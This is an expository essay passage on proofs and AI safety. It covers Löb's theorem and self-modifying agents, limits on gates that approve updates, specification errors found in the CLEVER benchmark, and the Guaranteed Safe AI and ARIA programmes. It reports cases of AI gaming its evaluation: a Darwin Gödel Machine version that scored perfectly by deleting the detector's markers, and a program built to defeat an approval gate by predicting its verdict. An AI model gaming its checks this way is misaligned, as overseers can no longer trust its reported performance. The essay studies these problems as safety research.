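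The method's main limit is that it needs a rule for the task. A language model can write the weights because somebody has already stated the rule, and a checker can certify them because the rule defines the right answer for every input. People train networks mostly for tasks where they have no such rule, such as recognising a dog or judging whether an answer is honest. None of the 12 certified networks is a transformer. A checker would also certify a network built from a mistaken rule, such as one that uses last year's tax rates.

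Combining written and learned parts lets the method handle more tasks but does not remove this limit. Suppose a learned network reads the date on a scanned letter and passes it to the certified calendar network. If the learned network misreads 2025 as 2026, the calendar network returns the correct weekday for the 2026 date instead of the date on the letter.

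## Agents that install successors on the strength of a proof

A certified network keeps its certificate only while its weights stay the same, but a coding agent can rewrite its own program. Each new version that an agent builds or installs is its successor, which may then build another. To stay safe through these changes, an agent could follow the rule that Gumbau Mezquita's theorem leaves open and install a successor only if it comes with a proof of safety. The rule works well when people outside the agent trust the logic of the proofs. However, a theorem of logic is an obstacle when the agent itself has to prove that a successor following the same rule will be safe.

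### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the environment, and a proof searcher. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the environment, the rewards and the program's own initial code. (This last part is not circular, since a program can contain its own description, just as some programs print their own text.)

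The searcher generates candidate programs together with proofs until one of the proofs ends in a "target theorem":

```
utility of switching to the candidate now > utility of continuing to search
```

The candidate then takes over and may replace everything, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side already accounts for every better candidate the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that if the axioms are consistent, each switch is the best choice available, not just an improvement on the present program.

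Some target theorems are easy to prove. Suppose the most rewarding action is to press a lever repeatedly, and the initial solver begins with a long set-up phase that earns no reward. A short proof then shows that interrupting the set-up to start pressing earns more than continuing it. The proof doesn't require calculating the reward from either course.

In general, the search is too slow to be practical. The searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs and gives longer programs a smaller share. If the language has 50 instructions, each additional instruction cuts a program's share by a factor of 50, so a program 10 instructions long gets about one part in 10^17 of the time. Schmidhuber proves that the searcher has an optimal order of complexity, but that ignores constant factors, and here the constant factor is about 10^17. He hopes that the machine will find a better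 searcher and install it. Until then, it can make only the improvements that it can prove useful within its limits of time and memory.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem also assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, which the machine cannot prove from those axioms.

### Löb's theorem

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system such as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency. Martin Löb found a more general version in 1955. Let □φ stand for "φ is provable". In Lean's case, this means that some text is a valid Lean proof of φ, which is a statement about texts that Lean itself can express. Löb's theorem is:

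```
If a system proves (□φ → φ), then it proves φ.
```

The sentence □φ → φ means that if the system proves φ, then φ is true. Anyone who trusts the system believes this about every φ, but by Löb's theorem, the system can prove □φ → φ only when it can prove φ itself.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is 0 = 1, as Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety*. Here □φ → φ means that 0 = 1 is not provable, or equivalently that the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this also proves 0 = 1, so only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency.

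The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself and amounts to "if ψ is provable, then φ". It also uses three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists as the Löb conditions. If the system proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. It knows that it can combine a proof of "A implies B" with a proof of A to get a proof of B. And it knows that whenever a sentence is provable, a check of the proof will confirm this. Now assume that the system proves □φ → φ, and reason inside the system:

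```
1.  ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ)       by construction
2.  □ψ → □(□ψ → φ)     from 1
3.  □ψ → □□ψ           checking a proof confirms it
4.  □ψ → □φ            from 2 and 3
5.  □ψ → φ             from 4 and the assumption
6.  ψ                  from 1 and 5
7.  □ψ                 because line 6 completes a proof of ψ
8.  φ                  from 5 and 7
```

The argument works for any φ, however false, so no consistent system can prove □φ → φ across the board.

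Löb's theorem also has uses. Levine describes a program called FairBot that cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If there is a proof that both cooperate, each will find it and cooperate. This conditional is provable and has the form □φ → φ, where φ is the statement that both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem φ is provable too.

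### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, worked out what Löb's theorem means for agents that rewrite themselves. Suppose an agent acts only after proving, in some system T, that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that is better at finding proofs but uses the same rule and the same T. The natural argument for installing the successor is that it will act only if T proves the action safe, and what T proves is true, so all its actions will be safe.

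The agent can confirm the part about the successor's rule by reading its code. To confirm that what T proves is true, it needs a theorem like this one, in which `⌜Safe a⌝` stands for the text of the statement `Safe a`:

```lean
theorem trust : ∀ a : Action, Provable ⌜Safe a⌝ → Safe a
```

Suppose T did prove `trust`. It covers every action, including wiping the disk, so T would prove that if wiping the disk is provably safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that wiping the disk is safe. The same argument applies to every other action, so the agent's safety test would approve all of them, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

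The agent might instead try to prove that its successor will never find a proof that wiping the disk is safe. But an inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that T cannot prove some statement would also prove that T is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove this claim about the successor either.

A stronger formal system can prove that a weaker one is trustworthy. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀ can install a successor that reasons in T₉, which can install one that reasons in T₈. After ten replacements, the agent reasons in T₀ and can no longer justify installing a successor this way. Each version can also prove less than the one before, even though it is meant to be an improvement.

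The obstacle arises when an agent cannot work out what its successor will do, perhaps because the successor will design further successors by methods that nobody has thought of yet. The agent then has to approve the successor's judgement in general. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes this as affirming in advance that any judgement the second agent might make is correct. The agent doesn't need to do this when it can prove directly that an update is safe. For example, it can prove that a faster sorting routine returns the same lists as the old one, or that a new version of the payment gate keeps the balance at 20 or above, without reasoning about provability. Most software verification consists of such direct proofs, and an agent can choose updates that are easy to prove safe.

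Yudkowsky and Herreshoff themselves constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. Favourable environments help too. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, shows that some proof-based agents can approve successors similar to themselves if they can prove a few basic properties of their environment, and that causal graphs with a certain structure are such an environment. ("Tiling" is the field's word for a design that reproduces itself from one version to the next, like a pattern of tiles.)

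### A checker that never changes

The simplest way around the obstacle is to let the agent change everything except the part that approves changes. Fallenstein and Kumar, in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), illustrate this with an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with an updated version. Before replacing itself, it requires a proof that the new version is safe until the next replacement. It also compares the text of the two versions to confirm that the replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, is either unchanged or removed.

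The argument for the safety of all later versions is then short:

```lean
theorem all_safe (versions : Nat → Agent)
    (first : SafeUntilUpdate (versions 0))
    (gate  : ∀ n, Accepted (versions (n + 1)))
    (sound : ∀ v, Accepted v → SafeUntilUpdate v) :
    ∀ n, SafeUntilUpdate (versions n)
  | 0     => first
  | n + 1 => sound _ (gate n)
```

`Accepted v` means that the checker has accepted a proof that `v` is safe until the next update. The assumption `gate` holds because every version contains the same replacement mechanism. The assumption `sound` is a reflection principle, a rule for inferring a statement from the fact that it is provable. By Löb's theorem, the checker's own logic cannot prove `sound`, so the people who build the system either prove it once in a stronger logic or assume it explicitly. The proofs that come with the updates don't depend on `sound` because they are about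 files and memory.

The definition of "safe" has to rule out changes to the replacement mechanism. Otherwise a new version could include an exact copy of the checker, pass the comparison, and overwrite the copy later.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* considers a similar restriction, under which a machine may rewrite only certain parts of its source code. It also mentions a stricter one, under which the second agent is not allowed to act and only helps the first find proofs.

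A fixed checker also fixes the agent's logic, so the agent cannot adopt a better way to check proofs if it discovers one, or a stronger axiom if it comes to need one. How much this matters depends on what the agent has to prove. Its planner, its memory and all of its neural networks can still change radically, and Lean's logic already covers nearly all of ordinary mathematics. Some safe programs can be proved safe only with a stronger axiom. The email agent that searched for a Lean proof of 0 = 1 was one of these, but putting a guard in front of the disk removed the need. So a fixed logic may well be enough for a very capable agent. The more practical worry is that proofs in a fixed system could become too long to check.

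### Replacing the proof checker

Jared Davis's theorem prover Milawa deals with the worry about length. Its initial checker accepts only simple steps, and a user can replace the whole checker with a new one. As Fallenstein and Kumar explain, the user has to supply a proof that every sentence provable with the new checker was already provable with the old one:

```
∀ φ, ProvableNew φ → ProvableOld φ
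```

A new checker might, for example, accept algebra in one step that used to take a thousand. This shortens proofs without making any new sentences provable.

Löb's theorem does not block this proof, because the formula only relates two kinds of provability and does not state that what the old checker accepts is true. Anyone who trusts the old checker can conclude that the new one is equally trustworthy, and the same reasoning applies to the next replacement. An agent built this way could keep improving how it checks proofs, but it could never adopt a stronger axiom. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest a looser rule, under which a new checker must be sound (everything it accepts is true) but may accept sentences that the old one could not prove. Confirming that a checker is sound requires reasoning about truth, which brings back the problem of reflection.

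### One large cardinal per update

Fallenstein and Kumar's own method lets an agent change its replacement mechanism as well. They work in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), and use a copy of HOL formalised inside HOL. A person uses the outer logic to reason about proofs in the inner one.

Fallenstein and Kumar need a model to get from "the inner copy proves φ" to φ itself. A model is a collection of mathematical objects in which the inner logic's axioms are true. An existing soundness theorem guarantees that everything the inner logic proves is true in every model. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that takes a statement φ, builds a model in which φ means the same as it does outside, and produces a HOL4 theorem linking the two. So if the inner copy proves φ, then φ is true in the model, and therefore true outside.

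Gödel's second theorem implies that this requires an extra assumption, which here is that a very large infinite set exists. Set theorists call its size a strongly inaccessible cardinal. Taking all the subsets of a smaller set never produces a set this large, and neither does joining smaller sets together, unless one joins as many of them as the large set has members. A set this large can contain a model of the whole inner logic. The usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, do not prove that such a set exists.

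The assumption is available only in the outer logic, so the method works for only one generation of successors. A successor that reasoned the same way about its own successor would need to assume a cardinal itself, and the outer logic would need to assume a second, larger one to justify trusting the successor's proofs. In general, an agent can trust proofs that assume n nested cardinals by assuming n + 1.

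Model polymorphism turns this into a rule that an agent can follow again and again. Let `Safe t v` mean that system v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t more updates. Let `LCA t` mean that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. The agent installs a new version v only if it comes with a proof of

```
∀ t, LCA t → Safe t v
```

From the existence of such a proof, Fallenstein and Kumar's reflection principle gives

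```
∀ t, LCA (t + 1) → Safe t v
```

Believing the proof uses up one cardinal, but installing v also uses up one update. For the first system, v₀, `Safe (t + 1) v₀` holds exactly when `Safe t v` holds for every v that v₀ would install. So t + 1 cardinals are enough to make v₀ safe for t + 1 updates, and v₀ satisfies the same condition it imposes on its successors.

Here is how the budget runs down over three updates:

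| System | Updates still to come | Cardinals its safety proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ | 3 | 3 |
| v₁ | 2 | 2 |
| v₂ | 1 | 1 |
| v₃ | 0 | 0 |

When v₀ installs v₁, it has a proof that v₁ is safe for two more updates, given two cardinals. The third cardinal justifies believing this proof. No version has a weaker logic than the one before it, unlike in the agent that went from T₁₀ down to T₀. All versions follow the same rule, in which t is a variable, so nobody has to decide in advance how many updates there will be.

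For safety over any number of updates, `LCA t` has to hold for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that this follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a much stronger assumption but not an unusual one in set theory. Researchers have also used it to justify certain definitions in dependent type theory. The cardinals are needed only to show that finite proofs about programs have true conclusions, and someone who doubts that the cardinals exist may still believe those conclusions. But weaker axioms can't prove that all such proofs have true conclusions, so anyone relying on the guarantee has to accept an assumption.

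HOL4 has checked the reflection principle. Its `Safe` predicate is a placeholder, and Fallenstein and Kumar's sample definition requires only that v is not equal to t + 1. They left applying the principle to an actual self-modifying system for future work.

### An agent that keeps its own proofs

*Strongly-normalising agents* (Bak, 2015), a short draft written in response to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, approaches the problem with an agent whose language is dependently typed and strongly normalising, meaning that every computation ends whatever order its steps are carried out in. The agent counts as knowing a proposition only if it holds a term that proves it. Its successor inherits all of the agent's terms and may add new ones.

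A successor never rejects a proposition that an earlier version accepted, because the successor still has the proof. An agent that receives a proof from another agent can check its type and install a successor that includes it. If agent A knows that agent B has a proof of a proposition, A can adopt the proposition by taking over B's proof.

This works because A already has y. The Löbian obstacle concerns proofs that nobody has found yet. An agent that approves a smarter successor must accept conclusions that the successor will reach later, and it has no terms for those. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff require a step from "for every x, I can prove φ(x)" to "for every x, φ(x)", and collecting proofs one at a time does not provide it.

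Bak also wants agents to keep their values. Each agent has a function V that gives every program a score, and it may install a successor only if the successor's program scores at least as high as its own under the agent's current V. As written, the condition constrains the successor's program but not the successor's V. If a successor with slightly different values scores well enough, it will use its own V to score the next version, and the values can shift a little at every step.

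The draft breaks off where it would have to let agents reason about values in general, with a note to explain the problem of "Type : Type". In a dependently typed language, types are themselves values, so they need a type. The simplest choice is a type of all types that contains itself. But this makes the language inconsistent: one can then write a term of every type, including false propositions, and some computations never end. Lean, Rocq and Agda avoid this with an endless ladder of levels:

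```
Type 0 : Type 1 : Type 2 : …
```

Bak's note mentions such a hierarchy as the next step. It would keep the language consistent, but an agent could reason about everything at one level only from a higher level, much as Fallenstein and Kumar's outer logic needs one more cardinal than the inner logic.

### Beliefs in place of proofs

Löb's theorem depends on three conditions, so another approach is to give one of them up. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own reasoning. It proposes two logics that avoid the obstacle and still give a defensible account of human-like knowledge and belief. An agent that relies on Lean proofs can't take this approach, because the three conditions are mathematical facts about Lean's notion of proof.

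An agent could also settle for high probability instead of proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong noted that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but did not show that such agents would preserve their properties. The paper sketches first results on whether agents that maximise expected utility would do so. An agent that approves a successor this way expects it to do well, which is a weaker guarantee than a proof that the successor never takes an unsafe action.

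### No gate accepts exactly the improvements

Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about its successors. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) examines how well any automatic gate can sort good updates from bad ones, whether it uses proofs, tests or another AI model as a reviewer. It defines a gate as sound if everything the gate accepts is a real improvement, and complete if the gate accepts every real improvement. No gate that always reaches a decision can be both sound and complete.

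A very simple score is enough to prove it. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and returns 1, and otherwise scores 0. Let p be the current program, which returns 0, and consider this candidate to replace it:

```
q():
    if gate(p, q) accepts then return 0
    else return 1
```

If the gate accepts q, then q returns 0 and is no improvement, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, then q returns 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete. A theorem by Stephen Kleene allows the definition of q to refer to q's own code. The same argument works for any score that depends only on what programs do and differs between at least two of them.

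Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result is close to Rice's theorem. Their proof adds a specific program that defeats the gate by predicting its verdict. This is an idealized version of an AI system learning to please its evaluator.

The theorem still holds if the gate only has to find some improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one, because the list might consist of copies of p and a single program that returns 1 only if the gate doesn't choose it. It also holds for a gate that flips coins and errs at most a third of the time, because a deterministic program could go through all the possible coin flips and follow the majority. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for an attacker to write q, but q still exists. The theorem does not cover gates that consult a person.

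A time limit does help. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it returns 1 within T steps, and the gate considers a fixed number of proposals. The gate can then run every proposal for T steps and pick one that scores higher than the current program. The trick with q no longer works, because running the gate takes more than T steps. If q runs the gate, it exceeds the limit and scores 0, so the gate can correctly reject it. Moser and colleagues extend this to agents that act in an environment, as long as there are finitely many actions, observations and steps, and the probabilities and rewards are exact fractions.

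### A rising score and a falling performance

A gate with a time limit is sound and complete only for the score with the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this score goes up every time and the true score goes down. With six tasks, the series looks like this:

| Version | Correct within the limit | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Score with time limit | True score |
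|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one answer and stops producing another that was slow but correct. The gate cannot distinguish a slow answer from a wrong one, so it registers the speedup but not the loss. After three updates, the agent has gone from solving every task to solving half of them, even though no program in the series tries to predict the gate.

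Proofs would not have prevented this, because every step raises the score under the time limit and could come with a valid proof that it does. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the lost answers. They leave open how fast performance could fall if the program that proposes updates adapts to the schedule of these checks.

### Soundness without completeness

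A gate doesn't have to be complete to be safe. If it rejects a harmless update, the agent keeps its current version and loses only the improvement. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that rejects everything is sound. Moser and colleagues recommend a more useful design, in which each update must come with a proof that it is an improvement and the gate only checks the proof. Such a gate always reaches a decision, and it never accepts a bad update if its proof system is sound. They describe the Gödel machine as the classic example.

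An agent that requires a proof misses infinitely many real improvements. A computer could in principle list all the improvements that have proofs, but no computer can list all the real ones. Proving that q is better than p may require proving that p runs forever, and there may be no proof of that.

This result is consistent with the Löbian obstacle. People who trust a proof system can know that a gate based on it is sound, but the agent behind the gate cannot prove this using that system alone. If the checker is fixed, people need to establish soundness only once. The agent can then go through any number of updates, all of them safe, without ever proving in general that its way of approving updates is safe.

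### Tests in place of proofs

The self-improving agents that people build rely on tests. In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code without the proof that a Gödel machine requires. The system tests each new version on a set of programming problems and keeps an archive of versions, which it modifies to produce more. The agent's tools and working methods changed, but its language model stayed the same. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, the share of problems it solved rose from 20% to 50%.

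No proof could have certified that gain, because nobody has a formal definition of being good at fixing bugs. But the tests were open to the kind of manipulation that Moser and colleagues describe. In one experiment, the researchers wanted to stop the agent from pretending to have run tools, so they scored it with a detector that looked for special markers in its logs. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers.

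A designer can use both methods for different parts of the same agent. The spending agent behind the gate `pay`, for example, could rewrite its prompts, planner and weights whenever tests suggest the change helps. Only a change to `pay`, or to the code that sends every payment through it, would need a proof.

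## Whether the proved statement means safety in the world

The proof inside `pay` shows that the balance never falls below 20, but not that the money went to the right person or that 20 was a sensible floor. A proof establishes only the statement its author wrote down, which may not express what the author meant. Even if it does, it describes a mathematical model of an account, a car or a patient, and the real one may behave differently.

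### A sort that returns nothing

Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts numbers, and specifies only that the output is in ascending order. This Lean function meets the specification:

```lean
def sort (xs : List Nat) : { ys : List Nat // ys.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) } :=
  ⟨[], List.Pairwise.nil⟩
```

`Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that no item is larger than any item after it. The function ignores its input and returns the empty list, which has no items to be out of order, so the kernel accepts the proof.

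The programmer also has to require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, written `ys.Perm xs`. Requiring only that every number in one list also occur in the other would allow the number of copies to change, so the function could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. If the output must be both sorted and a rearrangement of the input, every list has exactly one correct output.

Experts also write incomplete specifications. *The Specification Spectrum*, an article about telling AI systems what code to write, recommends testing general properties of a program on thousands of random inputs. Its sample test for a sorting function checks only that each item in the output is no larger than the next, so a function that always returned the empty list would pass.

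### Half the specifications in a benchmark

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) looks for such errors in CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems in Lean. Each problem has an English description and a human-written reference specification. An AI system first writes its own specification from the description and tries to prove it equivalent to the reference. It then writes a program and tries to prove that the program meets the reference.

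Sosso and colleagues ran three systems on every problem, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. If a system decided that a proof was impossible, it had to say why and support its answer with arguments or a counterexample. The researchers combined Claude's verdicts, inspected them, and sent them to CLEVER's authors. They concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were wrong, and CLEVER's authors accepted every one of these findings. Here are five of them:

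| Task | Flaw in the reference specification |
|---|---|
| Encrypt a text | It describes decryption |
| Find the largest prime in a list | It picks the smallest |
| Find the median | For some lists, it takes the midpoint between the smallest and largest values |
| Remove the vowels from a text | Returning an empty text passes |
| Answer YES or NO | Always answering YES passes |

In 21 cases the specification described a different task from the English text. More often, in 48 cases, the author made a slip in writing Lean. Missing parentheses alone accounted for 12. Suppose an agent's owner wants approval for large payments and a record of every payment:

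```lean
Large a → Approved a ∧ Recorded a
(Large a → Approved a) ∧ Recorded a
```

Lean parses the upper line as "if a payment is large, it needs approval and a record", so small payments need no record. The lower line is the rule the owner wants.

Some mistakes make a specification too strict for any program to meet, so the proof fails and somebody looks for the reason. Mistakes that make it too weak are more dangerous because the proof succeeds. Of the 81 problems with faulty definitions, Claude produced programs with valid proofs for 34, GPT-5.4 for 33 and Kimi for 24. Claude's 34 included 13 of the 17 problems where the fault clearly weakened the specification, but only 21 of the other 64.

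One half is probably too high an estimate for specifications that engineers review because lives depend on them, since nobody's safety depended on CLEVER. But CLEVER's tasks are far easier to describe than anything an agent does in an office.

The experiment also points to a remedy. Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty references, whereas comparing two separately written specifications exposed most of them. The comparison isn't foolproof, since both authors may make the same mistake. CLEVER's definition of equivalence also has a hole in it:

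```lean
∀ f, (∀ x, P f x) ↔ (∀ x, Q f x)
```

Two specifications P and Q are equivalent if any program that meets one on all inputs also meets the other on all inputs. If no program can meet either one, there can be no counterexample, so they count as equivalent even if P is about encryption and Q is about medians. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest preventing this by also requiring, for each specification, a program that provably meets it.

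For 13 further problems, the two specifications differed but both were reasonable readings of the English, and a proof cannot show which one the customer wanted.

### When a specification is easier to read than the program

People can catch errors in a specification only if they can read it. *Formal methods and dependant types are a trap*, an essay by a programmer, argues that types help because they are smaller and simpler than the code they check, "like a checksum". As programmers put more behaviour into the types, they lose this advantage, and the types become a second program with its own bugs. The essay quotes Simon Peyton Jones, one of the creators of the language Haskell, who thinks that a specification of everything a program should do becomes so complicated that nobody can be confident it matches what they intended.

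The objection is strong for some programs and weak for others. Two conditions specify sorting completely. A fast sorting program can run to hundreds of lines, but the extra length comes from making it fast, which the specification can ignore. Similarly, a few lines of Lean specified the much larger checksum network. Rules that only forbid something can also be short, even when the program they apply to is enormous. For example, `pay` needs one inequality, whatever model requests the payments.

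Nobody has a short specification for handling someone's email well, because it would consist mostly of exceptions. *The Specification Spectrum* makes this point about messy real-world applications in general, whose full specifications are often longer and harder to write than the applications themselves. The essay on dependent types adds that customers usually find out what they want by trying prototypes. A general-purpose assistant is an extreme case because its users bring it a new task with every message. People can realistically write and check only partial specifications for such a system, and meeting them is little evidence that it does its job well.

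### A theorem about a spring

A correct specification still describes a model. The textbook model of a weight on a spring has one law, in which x is the distance from the resting position, a the acceleration, m the mass and k the stiffness:

```
m·a = −k·x
```

Let v be the velocity and define the energy as

```
E = ½·m·v² + ½·k·x²
```

The energy E changes at the rate v·(m·a + k·x). The law makes m·a + k·x zero, so E stays constant. Since ½·m·v² is never negative, ½·k·x² can never exceed E, so x² ≤ 2E/k. If k = 4 and E = 2, the weight never moves more than 1 from its resting position.

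Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who advocates provably safe AI, uses this example to show that a proof can cover an unlimited future without simulating it. But if a child pushes the weight in time with its swing, the energy rises and the weight passes 1. The proof is still valid because it only covers a spring that nobody touches.

Models of people fail in the same way. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues verified parts of ACAS X, a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The model assumes that the planes follow the advice and have no mechanical faults, so the theorem no longer applies if a pilot descends when told to climb.

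### Provably safe systems

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that powerful hardware should run only programs that carry proofs of safety. They argued that anyone who wants to be sure an AI system never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons should refuse to run versions that don't provably obey those requirements. They wrote that however intelligent the system is, "it can't do what's provably impossible".

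*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), gives this idea a general form. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then supplies evidence, ideally a formal proof, that the system meets the specification in the world model. The specification may allow for chance:

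```
Pr[harm, if the world model is right] ≤ ε
```

To get from this to the real world, someone also needs the probability δ that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. The overall bound is then

```
Pr[harm] ≤ ε + δ
```

If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, the bound is just over 1%. A better proof can lower ε but not δ, which people have to estimate from experiments and judgement.

In a detailed 2024 critique of both proposals, Andrew Dickson argued that δ will stay large for the threats that matter most. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis software accounted for only about 20% of the risk.

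Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dickson considered the proposal that a machine for making DNA could come with a proof that its products are harmless. He argued that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state, and a map of a millionth of a human brain made by researchers at Google took up 1.4 petabytes. Misinformation is no easier to model, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when somebody posts it out of context. Even with a perfect proof, the owner of a DNA machine would have to check whether the physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

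Omohundro replied that he wasn't proposing to prove such things, and that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify instead of having to verify arbitrary ones. A DNA machine, for example, could accept only sequences that an approving body has digitally signed as safe. Its designers would then have to prove only that it checks signatures and that nobody can bypass the check. He said his aim was to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI systems, and cited bridges as evidence that structures designed using engineers' models can stand for centuries.

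A critic answered that the rules for building bridges work because the people using them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could obey every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. A capable AI system searching for a design that passes a check may find such an omission. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would not withstand powerful adversaries, and concluded that engineers need more detailed formal models.

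The two sides also disagreed about the container ship that lost power in 2024 and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. Omohundro saw the accident as a case for provable engineering. Another participant pointed out that a proof about the ship's design would not stop managers from cutting safety features, shipyards from doing substandard work or crews from ignoring the manual. Omohundro expects robots and detailed digital records to bring those steps under formal rules too, but this would require a model of the whole industry.

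Omohundro mistakenly argued that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, every safety property a system has must have a formal proof. The theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that hold in every mathematical structure satisfying the axioms. If Lean is consistent, the email agent that searches for a Lean proof of 0 = 1 is safe, but Lean cannot prove that it is.

Dickson is right about the strongest claims, since nobody has a world model in which to prove that a system never lies or never invents a bioweapon. But he overstates the case when he makes safety depend on complete simulation. The spring needed no simulation, and proving that a system follows the signature rule requires no biology. However, the rule moves the hard question from the proof to a committee, which has to decide which sequences are safe and can get it wrong.

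Defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI also objected that the framework allows probabilities and doesn't promise a failure rate of zero. Dickson answered that a DNA machine with a 1% chance of producing a pathogen is of little use, particularly when people are trying to make it fail. One supporter later suggested viewing the whole approach as a way to check the work of AI systems acting as extremely powerful software developers.

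Dickson also predicted that AI would help find proofs but would help little with models and specifications until it far surpassed human experts. For small programs, that prediction already looks too pessimistic. GPT-5.4 proved programs correct for 72 of the 78 CLEVER problems with sound references and a workable set-up, and the AI systems also found the errors in specifications that people had written. The audit provides no evidence about whether AI can describe a human body.

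### Where Safeguarded AI stands

The best-funded attempt to put the framework into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), launched under Dalrymple. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams began work on quantitative guarantees for these industries in April 2025.

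The programme has since dropped a plan to fund a team that would train specialised AI systems for the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the necessary skills. ARIA then cancelled the second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

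Ammann gives two reasons for the programme's new direction in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026): AI progress has been faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The £18 million set aside for training models now goes to open-source tools that AI agents can use to build models and proofs. The programme ends in late 2027.

The results of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme so far are modest compared with its original goal. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes the toolkit as something teams are still building and testing. The page highlights a group working on the supply of medicines, which interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models and picked out promising uses. The group is now working with companies to build and test them. Eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million,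 with goals ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

ARIA's stated reasons for changing course concern speed and politics, so the change doesn't show that models of the physical world are impossible. But the new target suits proofs much better. ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that attacks made purely by sending data to a computer have a bounded surface, which engineers can in principle describe completely. It excludes attacks that trick people, exploit wrong settings, tamper with suppliers or measure a device's physical emissions. It estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would leave most of the cost untouched.

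ARIA doesn't rely on proofs alone, even within these limits. The call warns that a specification may be incomplete and that the list of expected attacks may omit real ones. It therefore sets out eight-week cycles in which the builders spend six weeks writing and verifying a component and an independent team spends a week trying to break it. Both the attacks and the specification inform the choice of the next target.

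### Who could write the formula

Proofs of memory safety and access rules correspond most closely to safety in the world, because they concern states that the computer itself stores and controls. The designers of a programming language can define what it means to read beyond the end of a list, and the owner of a file can list who may open it. But the formula can still differ from the rule the owner intended. "Only Alice may open this file" becomes "only someone with Alice's password may open this file", and a stranger can trick Alice into sharing her password.

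Physical limits need an engineer or scientist who knows the equations and when they hold. The proof about the car in the crosswind no longer applies if a gust exceeds the limit assumed in the proof. Run-time monitors like Fulton and Platzer's can reveal such a failure, and Ammann wants the new toolkit to include similar checks. But a monitor can detect a gust only after it begins, so the car also needs enough room to recover.

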